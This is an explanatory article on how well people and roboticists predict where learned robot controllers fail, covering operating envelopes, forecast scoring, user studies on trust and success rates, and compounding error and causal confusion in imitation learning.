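# Predicting where robots fail: how well users and experts can anticipate the limits of learned robot controllers

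## What is a learned robot controller, and what is its operating envelope?

A robot arm is a chain of motor-driven joints with a gripper or tool at the end. Its controller is the software that sets where each joint should go next, many times a second. For decades, engineers wrote that software by hand for one task at one workstation. Robotics researchers now often train a neural network instead, using recordings of people steering a robot through the task. Robots controlled by such networks fold laundry, build boxes and make espresso. The network is called a learned controller, or policy, and it maps the robot's sensor readings, and often a written instruction, to the robot's next movements.

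Unlike a hand-written program, whose author can state the conditions it depends on, a learned policy comes with no such statement. It may work at one kitchen table and fail at the next, and neither its owner nor its developers have a document from which they could have predicted the failure. Studying how well people foresee such failures requires a way to describe the policy's limits.

### From the data sheet to the demonstration

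The UR5e is a mid-sized factory arm. Universal Robots' *UR5e Technical specification* (2025) lists a payload of up to 5 kg, a reach of 850 mm and a pose repeatability of ±0.03 mm, which is the spread to expect when the arm returns to the same commanded position. ABB's product page for the much larger *IRB 6710* lists a payload of 175 to 210 kg and a reach of 2.65 or 2.95 m, depending on the variant. The data sheet for ABB's *IRB 6700* also gives environmental limits for operation, which are a temperature of 5 to 50 °C (at most 40 °C if the arm feeds a high-speed press) and a relative humidity of no more than 95%. The engineer who programs the arm sets the remaining conditions, such as where the tray stands and which way the part faces in its recess. If somebody moves the tray by 5 cm, the gripper misses the part, and anyone who knows the program could have predicted that.

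A learned policy can control the same arm. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), a report from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a policy that folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, although its developers had collected no laundry data on that robot. The policy succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded in 80.6%. The arms' payload, reach and repeatability had not changed, and these specifications would not have helped anyone predict the policy's success rate, let alone which attempts would fail.

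Developers produce most such policies by imitation learning, which trains the network to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed (camera images and joint positions) with what the human operator made it do next. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the recorded images and the instruction. Ai and colleagues also include failed and clumsy episodes, labeled for quality and mistakes, and at run time they request the highest quality and no mistakes. The resulting policy has limits, such as a maximum table height or a minimum brightness, but they follow from the recordings and what the network learned from them, since the training procedure doesn't specify any.

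A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. A policy's training data is a partial guide to its limits. The success rates of π0.7 often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data and lie between 60 and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. But Ai and colleagues also report that it is hard to tell which tasks are new, because a dataset of that size may contain a related skill under another label or as an incidental part of some other job. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes failures that are "difficult or impossible for system designers to anticipate" and that can result from changes as small as the phrasing of an instruction.

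### One control cycle

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network with prior training on images and text, and extend it so that it outputs robot actions.

Each cycle begins with images from up to four cameras (one facing forward, one on each wrist and, on some robots, one at the rear). Each camera supplies its current image and up to six earlier frames. Software resizes the images to 448 by 448 pixels and adds the joint positions and a text prompt, which names the task ("peel vegetables"), the present step ("pick up the peeler") and the desired speed and quality. The prompt can also contain generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A vision-language model of about 4 billion parameters processes all of this. A smaller network then starts from random noise and refines it in five passes into a chunk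 of 50 actions, each a target for the joints or the gripper. A conventional low-level controller drives the motors towards these targets. After 15 or 25 actions, a new chunk computed from newer images replaces the rest.

Most of the robots in the *π0.7* experiments carry out 50 actions a second, so they start a new chunk of actions every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The UR5e arms carry out 20 a second and start a new chunk every 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. Until the next chunk starts, the arm follows a plan based on older images. This pattern is common, and Agia describes the general scheme as predicting h actions, executing the first k and evaluating the policy again.

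Two properties of this loop matter for prediction. First, a one-minute task takes 120 to 200 cycles at the faster rate, and every movement changes what the cameras record next, so a small early slip can leave the gripper in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. Second, each chunk starts from random noise, so the same images and instruction can lead to slightly different movements.

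### The operating envelope

Agia uses "operational envelope" to mean the range of tasks and environments in which one can expect a policy to perform competently. This is the right idea, but before researchers can test it, they have to define what counts as success, what counts as a condition, and how often a policy must succeed to count as competent.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines success with a function that assigns 1 or 0 to the whole course of a rollout, meaning one full attempt at the task. That function needs careful specification. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, as intended, then hovered over the table with the cup, set it down and knocked it over. Whether that rollout counts as a success depends on the criterion, which should be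 written down before the test. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robots working among obstacles, includes a strict criterion. Its "hard success rate" counts a rollout only if the robot completes the task without displacing other objects or touching the furniture. The same policy has a smaller operating envelope under this criterion than under one that only requires completing the task.

A condition is a specified setting of scene, object, camera, lighting, instruction and robot. Gao and colleagues sort the factors that can vary into 22 axes. Among their example factors, a change in lighting alters only the images, while a change in surface height also alters the movement the task requires. Other factors, such as an object's mass or friction, may not show in the images at all.

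Now let p(c) be the probability that a rollout under condition c succeeds. The operating envelope at threshold t is the set of conditions under which the policy succeeds at least that often:

E(t) = { c : p(c) ≥ t }

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, draws a "failure boundary" through the conditions where expected success equals 50%, which is the edge of the envelope at t = 0.5. (Makers of automated vehicles write down a related set of conditions, the operational design domain.)

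The right threshold depends on what a failure costs, which is also why prediction matters to the robot's user. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to put a vase on a shelf. If success is very likely, the owner can make the request and do something else. If it is unlikely, the owner may watch closely, teach the robot further, or decide that it should not try. Suppose that a failure costs L, that standing by costs w, and that a person who stands by always catches the vase. Leaving the robot alone is then cheaper when (1 − p(c)) × L is less than w, or equivalently when p(c) is greater than 1 − w/L. For a vase worth 40 euros and 5 euros' worth of time, the threshold is 0.875. For a plastic cup worth less than the time spent watching, leaving the robot alone is cheaper at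 any success rate.

The table below gives success probabilities for an imaginary policy that picks up a cup. All the numbers are invented.

| Table height | Dim light | Office light | Direct sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cm | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 75 cm | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 80 cm | 30% | 35% | 10% |

If the nine conditions occur equally often, the policy succeeds 70% of the time on average, but no cell has a success rate close to 70%. At a threshold of 0.875, the envelope consists of the six cells for the two lower tables; at 0.95, only three cells remain. A policy that succeeded 70% of the time in every cell would have the same average but no envelope at 0.875. The factors also interact. Going from office light to direct sun lowers the success rate by 5 points at the lower tables and 25 points at the highest, so someone who tested the lighting only at 75 cm would misjudge its overall effect.

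Measured envelopes can also be wide for one condition and narrow for another. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports 80 rollouts of four policies on a small arm, half at about 519 lux (normal light) and half at about 45 lux. No policy gained or lost more than one success in ten. Object position had some effect on the outcome. When the same policy was tested with the object in the same place, the results in bright and dim light matched in 29 of 40 pairs, compared with 23.6 expected by chance. The evidence is limited, with only ten rollouts per policy at each light level, and the estimated probability that dim light lowers average success by 10 points or more is 19%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, found a similar pattern. Success stayed between 90 and 100% through shadows, colour shifts and 500-fold changes in brightness, but successes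 clustered at object positions about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because the arm reaches best there.

Agia lists lighting among the changes to which VLAs remain highly sensitive, so it is not harmless to policies in general. An operating envelope is specific to one policy, its cameras and its task, so the width measured on one robot is weak evidence of the width on another.

### Average, condition and single attempt

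"Will it work?" can call for three different predictions. One is the average success rate over many rollouts under a mixture of conditions. If w(c) is the share of rollouts under condition c, this average is the sum of w(c) × p(c) over all conditions. The task success rate that developers usually publish estimates the average for the mixture of conditions in their own test. The average changes with the mixture. The imaginary policy above succeeds 25% of the time in a household with an 80 cm table and 92.5% of the time in a household with a lower one. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, two policies score 72% and 80% overall, but success depends so heavily on the starting conditions that choosing them less carefully might have led to a different conclusion.

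A prediction about the condition is an estimate of p(c), which is how often the policy succeeds under condition c, such as at a particular table in a particular light. Someone who could estimate p(c) accurately for every c would know the envelope at every threshold.

Even that person could not be certain what will happen on the next attempt. When p(c) is 0.9, the best guess is "success", and it is wrong one time in ten. Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from the coarse description, since "75 cm, office light" doesn't specify exactly where the cup stands or which way its handle points. A finer description would push the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Another part comes from the random noise at the start of every chunk of actions, which no description of the scene can remove. A single failure after a forecast of 90%, or a single success after a forecast of 30%, therefore doesn't show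 that the forecast was wrong.

### How to score a forecast

If one attempt can neither confirm nor refute a probability, judging a forecaster takes many attempts. The usual test is calibration: of all the rollouts to which the forecaster gave 80%, about 80% should succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, state the condition for a robot's own confidence, and it applies equally to a person's. With F for the forecast and Y for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), it reads

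P(Y = 1 | F = f) = f for every f between 0 and 1.

The Brier score is the average of (f − y)² over all rollouts, where f is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. A lower score is better. Suppose someone gives a robot an 80% chance of putting a vase away. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it drops the vase. If the true probability is 0.8, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 100% averages 0.20 and a forecast of 50% averages 0.25. Exaggeration and excessive caution both raise the average score, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

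Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster who knows only the imaginary policy's average success rate and always predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated over the nine conditions, because 70% of those rollouts succeed. Her Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who knows the success probability in each condition is also calibrated, but scores 0.10. A score of zero would require foreseeing the outcome of every attempt.

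Calibration in one setting also doesn't guarantee calibration in another. In a house where the only table is 80 cm high and the three kinds of light are still equally common, the robot succeeds a quarter of the time. If the first forecaster still predicts a 70% chance of success there, her score rises to 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing about robots would get by answering "50%" every time.

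## How well do people predict whether a robot will succeed?

Two studies from 2026 asked members of the public whether a robot arm would complete a household task, then showed them the attempt. Neither study collected probabilities, so the answers can't be used to compute a Brier score, but they can be compared with the expectations that the available evidence justified. The evidence about roboticists' predictions consists of examples and their own statements about how often robots surprise them.

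### Predicting from a success rate

Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or who repeatedly failed questions checking whether they had read the information. Of the remaining 101, 74 had little or no experience with robots. Each participant judged 16 real tasks, such as closing an oven door or moving a banana from a stove to a sink, taken from published evaluations of three policies. For each task, participants saw the request, a photograph of the robot before it moved, and a box that could contain any combination of four items: the robot's estimated success rate on the task, the most likely way it would fail, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure from that similar task. Every participant saw each of the 16 possible combinations once, including the empty box.

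After rating several statements on a five-point scale, the participant watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random with the measured success rate as the probability of success. If a policy had succeeded in four of five attempts at a task, the participant had an 80% chance of seeing it succeed. The "estimated" success rate in the box was this same measured rate, presented as the robot's own estimate. The estimate was therefore perfectly calibrated within the experiment, which an owner could not expect of a real robot's estimate.

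Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from how strongly participants agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. Of the four items, only the estimated success rate significantly improved the predictions, and with it participants were right 61.9% of the time.

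That beats a coin toss, which is too easy a comparison. The 16 success rates average 65.9%, so someone who ignored the box and always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time. Someone who read the estimate and predicted the more likely outcome would have done better, because they would have predicted failure on the four tasks with success rates below 50%. The table gives the expected scores of three such rules, calculated from the rates in the study's appendix.

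| Rule | Expected share correct |
|---|---|
| Always predict success | 65.9% |
| Predict success if the estimate is above 50% | 75.9% |
| Predict success only if the estimate is 80% or more | 66.6% |
| Participants who saw the estimate (observed) | 61.9% |

The last row is based on roughly 800 predictions, so the random choice of videos could shift these figures by a point or two. The best attainable score is 75.9%, because even someone who knows the robot's success rate can't be sure how a single attempt will go. Participants scored no higher than they would have by always predicting success.

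Part of the shortfall may come from how the answers were coded. A participant who read "70%" and marked "neutral" had understood the number reasonably well, but the analysis recorded a prediction of failure, which was wrong seven times in ten. The third rule in the table shows how much such caution lowers accuracy. One participant described a similar cut-off, saying that estimates below 70% felt "iffy". The 61.9% is therefore weak evidence that people misread success rates. Participants' stated comfort with the robot did rise with the success rate.

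Another sign of overconfidence is that when participants expressed the highest confidence in the robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, or roughly one failure in four. Their rating, "strongly agree", is not a probability, but such confidence would be misplaced for the vase in the earlier example, which required a success rate of at least 87.5%.

### When a similar task is a poor guide

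In the final questionnaire, 84% of participants called the robot's success rate on a similar task useful, compared with 79% for the estimate on the task itself. But seeing the success rate on a similar task did not significantly improve their predictions. The appendix gives a possible explanation.

Three lab members who did not know the study's purpose chose the most similar task for each of the 16 tasks, based on the skills the robot needed. They matched moving a can of soup to the refrigerator with moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The same policy succeeded in four of five attempts with the soup and one of five with the tea. For closing an oven door (80% success rate), they chose pushing down a toaster lever (20%), and they chose the toaster lever again for wiping a cutting board (100%).

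Someone who predicted success whenever the robot had succeeded at the similar task more than half the time would have been right 49% of the time, going by the rates in the appendix. That is no better than tossing a coin. In nine of the 16 pairs, the two tasks came from different policies, although the box attributed both to "the robot". That doesn't explain the poor result, because the seven pairs from a single policy also give 49%. Many of the rates come from only five attempts, so luck may account for some of the contrast between soup and tea. Other tasks or another way of judging similarity might give a better result. Nineteen participants said that their use of such data depended on how similar the tasks were, but careful human judgments of similarity would not have helped them with these tasks.

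Each of the four items of extra information made participants more likely to agree that they had enough information to assess the robot, including the three that did not significantly improve the accuracy of their predictions. An owner who reads a list of past failures could therefore become more confident in her predictions without making better ones. The list may still be useful, because someone who knows that the robot tends to drop things can be ready to catch them. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers publish failure cases for this reason.

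When asked what else they would like to know, many participants named the robot's strength, dexterity or sensors. These specifications provide little information about a learned policy.

### Betting on a robot

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had people bet money on a robot to give them a reason to think before answering. Each of 326 participants started with 10 dollars. Before each of three videos, they bet 2 dollars either on a robot arm putting a plastic water bottle into a bin or on the toss of a fair coin. A participant who wants to keep her money should bet on the robot if she thinks its chance of success is above one half. Participants also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The study combined the bet and the rating into a score for perceived reliability, from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5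 (very confident in the robot).

Each of the eleven groups saw a different first video. Five groups saw a failure, five saw the same kinds of failure followed immediately by a success, and one saw only a success. The table shows the average change in perceived reliability between the bets before and after this video. The standard errors range from 0.69 to 0.90.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
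|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle without grasping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Freeze: stopped for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Wrong object and place: put a marker into a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Wrong object: put a stapler into the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Wrong object: put a reusable thermos into the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

Every robot in the "failure only" column left the bottle on the table, so a person who only counted successes would have marked all five down equally. Participants instead reacted most strongly to clumsiness and hardly at all to a smooth movement with the wrong object. The evidence for a difference among the five failures is only suggestive (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correcting for several tests), but the written explanations fit the pattern. Almost half of those who saw a slip or a freeze gave the failure as a reason to bet against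 the robot, compared with 3 of the 30 who saw the stapler go into the bin. One person in the stapler group wrote that the robot was capable but might not pick the right item.

This reasoning has some basis, because a robot that lifts a stapler into a bin has shown that it can grasp, carry and release an object. But the video gives no reason to expect that it will choose the bottle next time. Choosing the wrong object can also do more harm than failing to grasp the right one. The owner loses nothing if the bottle stays on the table, but a thermos put in the bin may be gone by the next morning.

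Of the viewers who saw the robot put the thermos in the bin, 42% missed the error and reported that it had successfully thrown away the plastic bottle. People who judge a robot by its past performance need to recognise its failures, but they can miss one when the robot moves fluently.

In every video, a person steered the arm by remote control instead of a learned policy, and the participants were not told this. The experiment therefore measures how people revise their expectations after a failure, but it can't show whether their predictions about a real policy would be right. The failures are realistic, though. Violette and colleagues cite a 2025 report from a Toyota Research Institute team that describes learned policies missing a grasp, getting stuck at the start and carrying out the wrong task.

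### What three attempts justify

The first video showed some participants a failure and others a success. All participants then watched two successes, after which 95% of them bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5.

Suppose that a person begins with no idea of the success rate p and regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the probability density of p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f, and its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). For two successes and one failure the mean is 3/5, or 60%. The density is then 12p²(1 − p), and the probability that p exceeds one half is

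1 − (4 × 0.5³ − 3 × 0.5⁴) = 0.69.

Betting on the robot is therefore the right choice, with a 69% chance that the robot is better than the coin. The same formula gives only an 8% chance that p exceeds 0.875, the threshold for leaving the robot alone with the vase. A participant who mistook the thermos for the bottle would count three successes in three attempts and get a mean of 80% instead of 60%.

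The participants' confidence can't be converted into a probability, so we can't tell how much they overestimated the robot, if they did. Those who had seen only a failure in the first video ended with an average score of 3.88, against 4.58 for everyone else, so the early failure still affected their judgment. But perceived reliability also ended higher than it began in all eleven groups. That is reasonable for someone who started out undecided, but a record of two successes in three should have lowered the estimate of anyone who started out expecting four in five.

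One participant, who had watched the robot fail to put a marker into a mug and then succeed twice, wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved". A policy normally doesn't change between rollouts, so two successes after a failure don't mean that the cause has been fixed, whereas a person who fails and then succeeds twice may well have learned something.

Violette and colleagues expect that the recovery would not survive repeated failures, and they cite recency bias, the tendency to give the latest performance the most weight. Their experiment can't separate recency bias from simply counting successes and failures, because the two successes always came last. By contrast, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people's trust rose more when a robot succeeded early in a task than when it succeeded late, most clearly with a can and a glass. Which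 effect dominates may depend on the setting. Either would distort a forecast, because the order of successes and failures carries no information about p(c) when the policy and condition are fixed. Recent attempts deserve extra weight only if something has changed since the earlier ones, such as the owner buying a higher table.

### What roboticists can foresee

Experts know things about a policy that the public doesn't, including what was in its training data. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which reasoning from the training data leads to the wrong answer. A policy learned to pick up objects from a table using more than 3,000 demonstrations in which the objects, their positions and the surrounding clutter varied. The question is which change will do more harm: setting the table a few centimetres higher or lower, or having a person stand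 closer to it than anyone did in training.

In the trials, the policy's success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% after a small change in height, but stayed roughly the same when a person stood close to the table. One might expect the opposite, since the objects had been placed in many spots on the table and a person changes much more of the picture.

Majumdar and colleagues measured the normal rate over 30 attempts and each changed condition over 20 or more. Two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%, so chance can't explain the fall. The result for the person is less certain, because a true change of 20 points in either direction could go unnoticed in 20 attempts. The failure is easy to explain afterwards, because the positions in the training data varied in only two dimensions. Majumdar and colleagues describe the mistaken forecast as plausible to motivate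 a method that predicts such drops from edited camera images, but they do not report that an actual expert made it.

The same experiments included a second policy for the grasping task, built to a different design. It also succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions, but it was more vulnerable than the first to blue light and to a change in table height. An expert who knew the task and the average success rate would have had no reason to expect different weak points.

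Some roboticists say they find such predictions hard. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that people, himself included, are "not very good at judging progress in robotics". Charlie Kemp of Hello Robot, which sells robots for people with limited mobility, said in the AFP report *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (The Standard, 2026) that "you don't really know" whether a robot can do what you think it can until it tries. Both men build robots for a living and have nothing obvious to gain from saying this. In the same report, John Black of Brain Corp calls VLAs a "black box" that does not always act the same way twice. His company makes robots for narrow jobs such as cleaning floors, so he has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of general-purpose ones.

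Experts can also be too pessimistic. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks, including opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich, that he thought would push the state of the art. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot doing ten of them three and a half months later, and that Holson called the speed "wild". But the robot succeeded in only 52% of its attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. Its developers had also trained it separately for each task, using about eight hours of recordings to teach it to turn a sock inside out. Holson was surprised by how fast the field moved, but someone who underestimates the field's progress can still overestimate whether a particular policy will succeed in a particular setting.

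These examples and statements make it plausible that experts are often surprised, but they don't show how often, or whether experts predict better than the public. Finding out would require asking roboticists for probabilities before a set of trials and scoring their answers afterwards. The twelve changed conditions that Majumdar and colleagues tested would suit this well. Each expert would state p(c) for every condition, and their scores would be compared with the score of a forecaster who always answers 65%.

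### Judging robots by human standards

Hausman says people make these misjudgements because they rank feats by how hard they would be for a human. He told Understanding AI that a robot can perform acrobatics few people could manage, yet picking up a can of Coke "turns out to be very, very difficult". At the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human record. Running and dancing are simpler than they look in one respect, because the robot's movements don't change the floor. A bag of crisps, a pillow and a glass of water each behave differently when gripped, and the robot has to adjust to that behaviour.

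Most people would find it easier to push down a toaster lever than to pick a banana out of a sink and put it on a stove. In the appendix to Sheidlower and colleagues' paper, the policy that attempted both tasks succeeded with the lever in one of five attempts and with the banana in four of five.

People also tend to infer general ability from one impressive performance. This usually works when judging other people, because someone who can do a backflip has a healthy body and has practised everyday movements, such as picking up a can, since infancy. A robot may be able to do a backflip but not pick up a can. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do", and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* applies this remark to humanoid robots. A head and two hands may lead people to expect that a robot can do what they do with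 theirs.

Demonstration videos make prediction harder because companies choose which attempts to show. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. A robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and one that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to. A developer with either robot can therefore probably publish a good video, so a viewer can infer little about which robot she is seeing. She would learn far more from a single attempt chosen in advance, because the better robot is 90 times as likely to succeed in it. Some videos show a robot controlled by a person instead of a policy. The AFP report describes how 1X presented its household robot Neo while a person off to the side was steering it.

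### How people generalise from what they have seen

Experiments support the idea that people extend their judgments of a robot from one task to another based on the tasks' similarity and difficulty. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 32 people to rate on a seven-point scale how much they trusted a robot to perform certain tasks, showed them two tasks that it either completed or failed, and then asked for new ratings. One part of the experiment used a real robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and the other used a simulated self-driving car.

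After people watched the household robot do a task, their trust in it for that task differed from their trust in it for another task by an average of 0.28 points if the two tasks were in the same category and 1.78 points if they were not. Participants who had seen the robot succeed at a hard task also trusted it with easier ones, but success at an easy task did not carry over in the same way to harder ones. In the driving part of the study, the gap in trust was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. The loss of trust after a failure appeared to carry over in the opposite direction, from easy tasks to hard ones, but this result was not statistically significant.

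One participant, who had watched the robot pick up a bottle, trusted it with a can of crisps because the two have a similar shape. Soh and colleagues programmed the robot's successes and failures in advance, so their experiment shows that people make such inferences but can't show that the inferences are wrong. In the other study, a learned policy scored 80% and 20% on a similar pair of objects, a soup can and a tea bottle, so inferring success from similar shape can be badly wrong.

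Participants with more experience of robots also tended to trust the robot more from the start. This association is weak and is not evidence about accuracy, but it is a reason not to assume that familiarity alone makes people more careful.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the same kind of inference for language models, whose answers are easy to check. People estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 topics, such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

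For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, a small language model could predict the changes from the text of the questions. In the model's predictions, a wrong answer was more likely to change people's estimates than a right one (46% against 32%). The model also reproduced the asymmetry that Soh and colleagues found with robots. A correct answer to an easy question about colours barely affected people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer lowered them.

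People made wrong inferences where a model's abilities were uneven in a way that human abilities are not. One model correctly tracked the positions of players in a puzzle about a football match, so people expected it to solve an almost identically worded puzzle, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how much such inferences would harm a user who relies on a model only when her confidence exceeds a threshold. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score with a threshold of 50% but the worst with a threshold of 99%, which suits tasks where errors have serious consequences. They conclude that more capable models can make people overconfident. At the higher threshold, however, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so repeating the study could easily change the order. This part also uses the small model's predictions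 of people's beliefs rather than their own answers, and newer language models have long since replaced all eight.

The reasoning behind the finding holds regardless of those numbers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second is good for all of mathematics. She then gives the second model single-variable problems, and it makes more mistakes for her than the first, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

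The same can happen with a robot. Its owner largely determines the mix of conditions it meets by choosing what to ask of it and where. A policy with a wider operating envelope can therefore fail more often in use than one with a narrower envelope, if the owner can't tell where the wider envelope ends.

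## Why do learned controllers fail in scenes that look ordinary?

People judge a scene by the objects in it, but a policy's success also depends on things a photograph of the scene doesn't show, such as how far the arm has strayed from the demonstrated path or which part of the image the network relies on. A failure can have several causes, though researchers have found ways to separate most of them.

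### Small errors that grow

A policy learns from the states that the demonstrator visited, a state being the position of the robot and everything around it at one moment. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and tips the cup, and no demonstration contains a tipped cup, the policy has not been trained on what to do next. Its next movement may make matters worse, a problem roboticists call compounding error.

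The simplest calculation assumes that the steps of a task are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. If the policy gets each of T steps right with probability 1 − ε, its success rate is (1 − ε)^T. Over 100 steps, the success rate is 37% if the policy gets each step right 99% of the time, and 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Small errors in estimating per-step reliability therefore cause large errors in the forecast. Someone who believes that each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, when the true figure is 99%, will forecast 61% instead of 37%, and nobody can spot a difference of half a percentage point by watching a robot work.

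In practice one mistake makes others more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that allows for this. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost over T steps, then

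J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of at most about ε at each, and may then incur the full cost on every remaining step. The bound, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, is tight, meaning that on some problems the cost does grow with the square of the task's length. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. A program that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item would make about one mistake in 100 items, but by their formula it can make about 29 when it has to work from its own previous output.

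The extra cost can grow in proportion to T, instead of T², if the expert also shows what to do after the policy's own mistakes. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, runs the policy, asks the expert which action she would have taken in each state it reached, adds her answers to the training data and trains the network again. For a policy with an error rate of ε in the states that it visits itself, the bound is

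J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. But u is small only if an expert could put the mistake right within a few steps. She can push a cup back into place, but she can't mend a broken vase. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

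An action on a game controller with a few buttons can be counted as right or wrong, but a joint angle can take any value, so a policy that sets one is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error during execution can then exceed the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a single push dies away. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and recordings that don't reveal which system the policy is controlling. Each expert's corrections steady her own system but destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert.

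That result describes the worst case for policies that respond smoothly and almost deterministically to the current state. The proof may not apply to a policy that has either of two features of π0.7, random starting noise and chunks of actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially when the controlled system is stable by itself. A low-level controller that tracks position targets can make a robot arm stable in this way, but it can't stabilize a cup that is already tipping over. For less stable systems, the paper shows that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording helps, because the data then include small deviations and the expert's responses to them.

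Some policies recover from mistakes without being trained on demonstrations of recovery. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry that often corrected its own mistakes and continued the task, sometimes with the other arm. The same team's earlier single-task policies never tried to recover. The developers think that training on 100 tasks gave the policy more actions and situations to draw on. The T²ε bound therefore gives the worst case, and the actual damage may be smaller. When the gripper misses, an observer usually can't tell whether the policy can still recover, because they don't know whether the training data included anything like the resulting state.

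### Cues that accompanied the right action

Compounding error starts with a mistake, which a policy can make even in an undisturbed scene if it has learned to rely on the wrong part of the image. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other the same image with the dashboard blacked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second network drives well despite receiving less information.

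To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on simple control problems and video games. The networks in each pair had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in recordings held back from training. When they had to act themselves, the networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as their counterparts, or never did. In Pong, the network shown the number predicted the expert's moves better than its counterpart but played worse.

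A similar reversal occurred in a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, set in a realistic video game. A network that also received the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but it drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions on average instead of 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot. A developer who compared the two networks by their accuracy on recordings would have chosen the one that drove worse.

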